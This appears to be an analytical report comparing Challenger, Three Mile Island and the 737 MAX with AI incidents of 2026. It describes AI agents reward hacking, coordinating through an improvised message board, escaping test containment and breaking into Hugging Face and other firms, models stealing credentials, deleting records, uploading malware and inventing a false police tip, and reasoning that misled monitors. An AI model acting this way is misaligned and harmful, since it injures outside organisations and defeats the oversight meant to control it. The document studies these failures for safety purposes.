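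Barkett and colleagues write that production pressure had "progressively reversed" the burden of proof. Testimony to the Challenger commission suggests that the burden reversed in one evening, although the standard for acceptable damage had slipped over several years. Lund said that NASA had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, and that he did not realise until days later that the roles had switched.

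The commission's official account is also less charitable than Vaughan's. It concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer", whereas Barkett and colleagues follow Vaughan in stressing that those who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Both could be true, since people who want to please a customer may find weak arguments convincing.

Mechanisms other than pressure and past success were also at work. In July 1985 NASA formally barred further launches until the ring problem was addressed, but the booster project's manager then waived the bar for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the bar or the waivers. The Challenger commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the evening before the launch. Pressure, false assurance,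 secrecy and weak oversight were all present at NASA, so the combination does not set AI companies apart. This counts against Barkett and colleagues' argument that the mechanisms "appeared singly" in the historical cases but operate together in AI companies.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. Operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

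This is the classic example of a normal accident. Barkett and colleagues accept that reading but add that staff had spent years handling minor faults with informal workarounds, often without reporting them, until daily practice was far from the written procedures. They also call the accident an example of structural secrecy, because they say safety information never reached people with the authority and knowledge to act on it.

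The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for events of this kind. In September 1977, for example, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The organisations with authority therefore had important information, but operators did not receive the instructions that should have followed from it.

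The difference affects the remedy, because a better system for reporting problems upwards does little good if leaders ignore the reports. The Three Mile Island commission therefore called for fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and practices, and "above all" in the attitudes of the regulator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Of the three cases, the 737 MAX is the clearest example of commercial competition leading to a technical fault. According to Barkett and colleagues, Airbus announced a new airliner, the A320neo, and Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying its 737. Modification was quicker and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over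 the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

Barkett and colleagues use the case to show how independent oversight erodes. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. According to the paper's summary of a congressional investigation, FAA managers also overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

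False assurance also played a part. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, report that Boeing offered the system's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe. The version in the airliner had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well an AI model performs.)

### What carries over to AI companies

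Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms in the companies that build the most advanced AI. Some of their claims rest on documents, while others assume that AI companies behave as NASA or Boeing did.

| Mechanism | Claim about AI companies | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Those who argue for caution have to overcome those who argue for speed | Government documents show national rivalry; the shift in the burden of proof is mostly analogy |
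| False assurance | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend | Documents show that tests miss bad behaviour; the effect on later releases is analogy |
| Structural secrecy | Safety findings may not reach or influence those who decide on releases | Public statements by researchers who left |
| Erosion of oversight | Companies define, carry out and enforce their own safety policies | The companies' published policies |

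The claim about oversight has the best support because anyone can read the policies, but "erosion" is a misleading word for the problem. The FAA had decades of experience as a regulator before it came to rely on Boeing, whereas AI companies have never had such a regulator. Their situation is closer to an absence of oversight, so the remedy is to build an institution rather than restore one.

The statements by former staff are real evidence, but they may point to production pressure more than to secrecy. A researcher who resigns because leaders put products before safety is describing leaders who probably knew about the safety concerns.

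Barkett and colleagues support their point about the burden of proof with works such as the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and a 2014 book by Bostrom. Neither is evidence of how a company today decides whether to release a model. To establish the parallel with Challenger, researchers would need the equivalent of Lund's testimony, such as minutes of a meeting at which managers asked a safety team to prove that a model was dangerous.

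Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could show companies learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance, they suggest looking at when companies change their safety policies. Companies that are learning would change them after new safety information, while companies where deviance is becoming normal would loosen them after competitive events such as a rival's release.

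They also admit that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and that several publicise the risks. They reply that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same. The Challenger accident partly supports this, because Thiokol's engineers understood the danger and still could not stop the launch.

### Designing the hazard out

Kroll and colleagues draw a more technical lesson from past disasters. They argue that AI developers concentrate on improving components, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its output. Since sound components can still interact badly, they would prefer to redesign the whole system so that the hazardous state cannot arise, and to add controls only where that is impossible. A factory safety guide from 1915 applied the same idea, recommending that machines be built so that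 a worker had to carry out the safety step before the job could go on.

The usual alternative is to leave the hazard in place and tell a person to watch for it. Kroll and colleagues give the Tempe crash as an example, describing Uber's operator as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system.

The Challenger accident shows what can happen when an organisation adds checks instead of removing a hazard. In October 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flight, NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design and relied partly on a pressure test for leaks. The test could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas, and by 1984 NASA thought such holes were the most probable cause of the damage.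 The test was meant as a safeguard but had probably made the hazard worse, as Perrow would have predicted.

Kroll and colleagues answer Perrow with an argument from Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose theory of accidents underlies STPA. Extra controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Controls added later tend to stop matching the real system. Removing a hazard avoids the dilemma because it reduces both risk and complexity.

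It can also reduce what the system can do. Denying an AI agent permission to delete records prevents it from destroying a customer's database, but also from tidying it up. Kroll and colleagues do not measure how AI systems built in this way compare with ordinary ones, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how well Leveson's methods work for AI.

### Counting only the disasters

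Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happens only after a disaster. The cases show how drift can lead to catastrophe but not how often it does. Suppose that 90 out of 100 organisations drift and the only disasters happen at two of those 90. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find drift every time, although 88 of the 90 drifting organisations had no disaster.

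NASA's managers made a similar mistake on the evening before the launch. They looked only at the temperatures of flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Challenger commission added the flights without damage, the pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, but only three of the 20 at 66°F or above did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

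Barkett and colleagues reply that the full evidence of drift exists only after a failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more plausible that AI companies drift too. But if drift is present in every industry and disasters are rare, finding it in an AI company does little to show how likely a disaster is there. Researchers would need to compare organisations that drifted and failed with similar ones that drifted without failing.

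### Organisations that stay safe

Perrow's critics have studied some organisations of the second sort. High-reliability theory, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, is about groups such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, who run complex and tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations treat small irregularities as warnings. They let responsibilities overlap so that people check each other's work, and when something fails, they investigate to improve the system rather than to find someone to blame. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, also examined three organisations that manage high risks successfully.

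The theory is a strong objection to the idea that disaster is inevitable, but organisations can fail to maintain good practices under pressure. After the US Navy introduced a strict safety programme for submarine hulls, it lost only one more submarine, the USS *Scorpion*. Kroll and colleagues report that the Navy had cut back the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service sooner during the Cold War, though the cause of the sinking remains disputed.

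Software engineers at Google and elsewhere set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail over a period. If a service exceeds it, the company can delay new features until the service is stable again. The method works because managers agree to the rule before they know which launch it will delay, and because customers quickly notice an unreliable service. A company has less to gain from preventing a rare catastrophe whose harm would fall mostly on others. Kroll and colleagues think that in such cases the commitment has to come from regulation or other outside pressure.

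Changing who reports to whom may not be enough to prevent accidents. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar office for AI companies, with the power to stop a release. NASA's office may have prevented some accidents, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* recounts that in the years before the 2003 Columbia accident, NASA came to regard foam hitting the shuttle's wing as normal, much as it had regarded damage to the O-rings before Challenger.

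### A component that can work around a safeguard

Unlike an O-ring, a capable AI agent may be able to look for a way past an inspection. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents that OpenAI was testing chained together several security flaws to escape containment, and broke into systems belonging to others. This became known as the Hugging Face incident.

Kroll and colleagues would resist treating AI as a special case, and they reject the idea that AI is a source of disaster in itself. They point out that ordinary hardware and software have always surprised their designers. On one shuttle mission, a crack turned one kind of electronic part into another, and the control modules began to read the same sensors differently. But their argument does not fully address components that, unlike the cracked part, can adapt to what engineers do about them.

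This difference makes some of the older lessons more important. Safeguards that seem independent may fail together if an agent searches each one for a weakness. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety, because a model, unlike an O-ring, may behave better when it recognises a test. Removing a hazard depends less on the agent's cooperation than most controls do. A test computer with no network connection gives an agent far fewer ways out, but it also makes the test less realistic and the work slower, drawbacks that people under production pressure try to avoid.

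## AI incidents of 2026 and their social causes

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on computers it thought it had sealed off from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google then confirmed that their own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Investigators can follow the technical side of these cases closely because the companies kept transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning, but much less has been published about what staff knew and decided.

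### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, to measure the most the models could do. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, accounted for a smaller share.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, in which the agents looked for ways to pass the test without solving the tasks as intended. Training had probably encouraged this, since OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs and sometimes earned a reward.

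The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate. They were working on separate tasks but left each other notes on an internal service that supplied software packages, using it as a message board. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

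METR and Redwood found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

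### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first note on the message board | No known response |
| Late May | Used the board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the software service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
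| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders repaired and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new board | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | Continued to work against OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
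| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the activity to Hugging Face |

OpenAI does not name the team that saw the May activity or explain whom it told. On 26 May, agents also used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in. The research model was still in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI says training reinforced this kind of improvised communication, so closing the board in May might have changed the model's later behaviour.

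The alert of 27 June led to a more serious error of judgement. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes this among the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In this case the staff had missed little, since they knew roughly what the agents were doing, though they apparently did not know that the agents had gained administrator rights the day before.

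They learned of the administrator rights on 5 July, after the service had failed. Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the gaps they knew about and told the manufacturer. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The people who handled the June alert had known about the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

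The repairs therefore addressed the flaws that agents had already used, but not their habit of searching together for new ones. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight GMT on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" fits this sequence well, because the warnings did not reach the people who needed them, though nothing suggests that anyone hid them. The evidence for normalisation of deviance is weaker. Staff tolerated alarming behaviour on 27 June, but one decision cannot show that they had gradually come to see such behaviour as normal.

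OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter summary, it writes that they "should have". The summary also lists weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated the warnings among the causes of the incident.

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own network. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI staff linked the alert to the Hugging Face break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

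### Whether monitoring would have prevented the break-in

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning (their chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. The tests also ran without the instructions, filters and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

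OpenAI left out all of these protections because it wanted to see what the models could do without restrictions, and it relied on the sealed environment to prevent harm. This one decision removed several safeguards at once, so if the environment failed, almost nothing else could prevent harm. Some of the gap was hard to avoid, because a filter that blocks hacking would interfere with a test of hacking skill. But OpenAI could still have run a valid test with a monitor that only read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff.

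After the incident, OpenAI ran its chain-of-thought monitoring on the records and concluded that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the version that existed in early July might have done worse.

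An alert also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the test run. On 19 July, they began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. Before then, the agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert a day ahead would probably have been enough to prevent harm, though it might not have been under the practices of June and July.

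### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three cases in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A fourth case came to light in August.

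All four happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models did have internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not need to find a way out. Anthropic attributes the open access to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about it.

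In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and, in four runs, attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the roughly one hour before the registry's security systems removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model took that company's credentials and used them to enter one of its databases.

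An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. In the remaining case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic had missed the January case because its July search, which relied on AI agents to find relevant records, left out a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omitted records in August while preparing material for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

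The affected organisations went months without a warning. The earliest of the three original incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not identify them until 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January case. On 2 September, before the company disclosed that case, Congressman Greg Casar wrote to it that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar (2026) also noted that Anthropic had not answered a question about whether anyone saw unusual network traffic before 23 July.

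Part of the reason is that Anthropic's large effort since the spring to secure its own systems overlooked tests, "and third-party evaluations above all", as the company concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic monitored some risky tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had not checked that it was correct.

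The four incidents shared a contractor, and one organisational fault gave all four models the opportunity to misbehave. The incidents are therefore not necessarily four separate failures of safety training, even though they involved different models over several months. Models in properly sealed tests did not have the same opportunity, so it is unknown whether they would have misbehaved too. The number of incidents is better evidence of how long the fault lasted than of how common the misbehaviour is.

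### From misconfiguration to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) The models had false information about their situation and, as in any test of this kind, instructions to attack something. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

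The company still thought that the incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment, but by September it also blamed two forms of misalignment. One was "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to complete a task even when this could do harm.

The new view came largely from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and edited what it saw to make the signs of a real network clearer. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Something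 about being in the middle of the task seems to have distorted its judgement.

The other models had different faults. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model's good behaviour was partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. This removed one reason for the optimism in July.

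Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and says it did so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The July explanation was also more comfortable for a company that sells the models, since a wrong network setting is easier to fix than a tendency to rationalise. But Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks and published the transcript of the most serious case.

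A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the later explanation. The institute gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Because the internet access was intentional, a misconfigured network cannot explain what the model did.

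Biased reasoning can also weaken monitoring, a remedy in which OpenAI places much of its confidence. Anthropic tested several new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a set that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written claims that it was in a simulation misled them too. OpenAI's agents had stated their intentions openly, which made them easier to catch.

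### The false tip and the cases at Meta and Google

On 18 July, while OpenAI's agents were still active, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police site that asks the public for information.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from the company's account of the incident. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

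Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that such cases involve grieving families and investigators who need real answers.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic considers their effects minimal and the actions much less serious than the break-ins. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task, as OpenAI's agents had done on a far larger scale.

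Incidents at Meta and Google were more like the break-ins. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta acknowledged that its models had also hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Where fixing the social cause would have been enough

The table covers the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. Discovery means the moment when the developer understood what its model had done to outsiders.

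| Case | Technical failure | Social condition | Time to discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication | Staff did not pass on or act on warnings; no reasoning monitor on these tests | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Intruders on 41 servers; loss of credentials, some internal data and private code |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Kept attacking when it could not abandon the task | Misunderstanding with contractor; nobody checked the network | About 7 months | Break-ins at outside organisations |
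| Claude Opus 4.7 | Did not check whether it had permission | As above, plus a fictional target with a real company's name | Up to about 3 months | Theft of credentials and user data; deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Biased reasoning, recklessness | Misunderstanding with contractor; nobody checked the network | Up to about 3 months | Malicious software on 15 systems; break-in at a security company |
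| Anthropic's research model | Misread evidence that its target was real | Misunderstanding with contractor; nobody checked the network | About 1 month | Break-in at one company |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the police | Invented a witness report | Loose instructions for a test on live websites | At most 81 days | False tip, which the site marked as spam |

Each of these incidents required both a social and a technical failure, and this is clearest in Anthropic's four break-ins. A simple check of the network connection before the tests began would have kept the models from reaching any outside organisation, however badly they reasoned. Better alignment might also have prevented the harm, since a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would have done little damage.

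Fixing the network would not have corrected the misalignment, however, and the AISI test showed what Mythos 5 could do when it had internet access for legitimate reasons. In simulations of its PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. A company that repaired only its test environments would only postpone the problem until it gave the same model real work on the open internet.

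Better planning would also have prevented the false tip. Anthropic could have used copies of web pages instead of live ones, or blocked form submissions. A written rule against submitting forms would have offered less protection, because Claude models worked around restrictions in other cases from the same period.

The Hugging Face incident is harder to judge. OpenAI had sealed its test environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so there was no single setting a careful employee could have checked. OpenAI could still have prevented the break-in by stopping the tests in June or by not restarting them on 7 July, since the agents could act only while a test was running. It did pause the tests briefly in early July to fix known flaws, but the agents found another way out within about a day. The company would have had to keep the tests stopped until it understood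 how the agents were communicating and why.

Better communication between OpenAI's teams would therefore probably have prevented this break-in, though less certainly than a network check would have prevented Anthropic's. But OpenAI would still have had a model that cheats, persists and recruits help. The technical problem also extended beyond one model and one test. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights.

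Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural when changing any single agent would barely alter it. These conditions were only partly structural in that sense. Models from four companies entered outside systems within a few months, and a government institute had similar trouble, which suggests a shared way of working. At OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, testers removed safeguards to measure what a model could do and did not monitor it closely enough during the tests. A reform at OpenAI alone would not have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked.

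Yet each developer could make most of the necessary changes without waiting for its rivals. By the end of August, Anthropic had built software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and set rules for outside testers. As with Uber after the Tempe crash, the speed of the changes suggests that the earlier practices were avoidable despite competition. But OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research, including a pause in some training, and a company that expected a rival to press ahead would find these harder to accept.

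### How far competition was to blame

The published reports contain much better evidence of organisational lapses than of competitive pressure. OpenAI gives dates for the lapses but does not explain why on-call staff let the June test continue or why the company restarted testing so soon after the July repairs. Both decisions might be explained by a deadline, a belief that the environment was secure, or the lack of a rule about when unusual behaviour by agents should stop a test.

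The best evidence of pressure comes from training. Anthropic writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and reward) faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. Some rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks that did not work. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms. OpenAI found that the scale of its training made it hard to ensure that models could solve every task as intended.

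Flawed training environments can produce dangerous behaviour. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

Together these findings suggest a pathway in which haste leads to flawed training tasks, the flawed tasks teach a model to cheat, and the model later attacks an outside system to pass a test. The evidence is strongest for the second step, that flawed tasks teach a model to cheat. It is still a hypothesis that cheating in training caused Anthropic's incidents. In August the company suspected that such cheating had contributed, but in September it could find no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which had not become more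 common during training. It is also uncertain why Anthropic was producing environments so quickly, since the company does not say. Competition is a likely reason, but any developer whose models keep improving needs harder training tasks, even without competitors.

The AISI case is another reason for caution about blaming competition. The institute had no product to launch or rival to beat, yet it gave a powerful model open internet access without its usual safeguards. Testers everywhere want realistic results, and they may all have underestimated what the models would do.

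Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so everything known about the warnings in May, the decision in June and the repairs of 5 July comes from OpenAI. Admitting that it cut corners to keep up with a rival would hurt a company more, in court and with customers, than admitting a lapse in its procedures and promising to correct it. The companies' silence about competition is therefore weak evidence that competition played no part.

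Evidence of pressure came from employees who talked to journalists in the case of the Tempe crash, and from testimony to a presidential commission in the case of Challenger. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports include no comparable material, such as the testing schedule or the messages in which staff discussed whether to stop.

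## How companies, staff and investigators have behaved

Besides incident reports, the public record shows that AI companies have rewritten their safety policies, paused training, shelved a model, backed appeals for a slowdown, negotiated terms with outside investigators and dismissed safety staff. These decisions help test the common claims that competition erodes safety and that distrust keeps facts about technical failures from the people who need them.

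### A promise that came to depend on rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

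Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, changed this. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the change was "driven by a collective action problem". The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.

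Anthropic therefore split its measures into two lists. It expects to carry out the first whatever its rivals do. It recommends the second to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and search the logs for signs of trouble. Under the industry list, a company would need a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It would also need controls that its own chief executive could not get around.

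Anthropic still promises to act on the longer list, or to match its rivals, under certain conditions:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
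| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises commits Anthropic to wait in a close race against a careless rival, though it could still choose to. Several race models predict the deepest cuts to safety in that situation. The promises also depend on Anthropic knowing what its competitors are doing, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

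This is a company's own statement that competition changed a safety commitment, which is stronger evidence than an analogy with NASA or Boeing. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure it expected. Anthropic's announcement of the new version (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. The political climate had turned against regulation, and tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.

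Some of the higher requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would face the same obstacle but could wait until security improved. A company with competitors risks falling behind if it waits, so the technical difficulty gives it a reason to change the rule.

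The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside review. The company argues that its original policy set off a "race to the top", since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Rivals can therefore copy each other's precautions as well as their haste, at least while the precautions are manageable. Anthropic found the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 manageable, but it doubts that later ones will be.

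Barkett and colleagues suggested judging companies by whether they change their policies after learning something about safety or after a competitor's move. Anthropic made its February revision in response to a general forecast about its rivals, so it fits neither description well. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since then. Their number does not show why Anthropic made them, since a revision can tighten a rule, loosen it or correct its wording.

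### Safeguards on internal models and the dispute over speed

Safety policies and reports have often focused on the models a company releases, but the company may use its most capable models internally well before release. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, the GovAI researcher Alan Chan told reporters that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that companies had not always deployed safeguards for them. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Chan considered this a potential factor in the recent incidents but did not point to a specific case. Chan also suspected that the safety tests companies publish do not represent how they use their models.

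Chan is a critic with ties to the industry, having just written a paper on automated AI research with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, among others. But both companies left safeguards out of the tests that led to the July break-ins so they could measure what the models could do. The omission is therefore better evidence of a gap in oversight than of competitive pressure.

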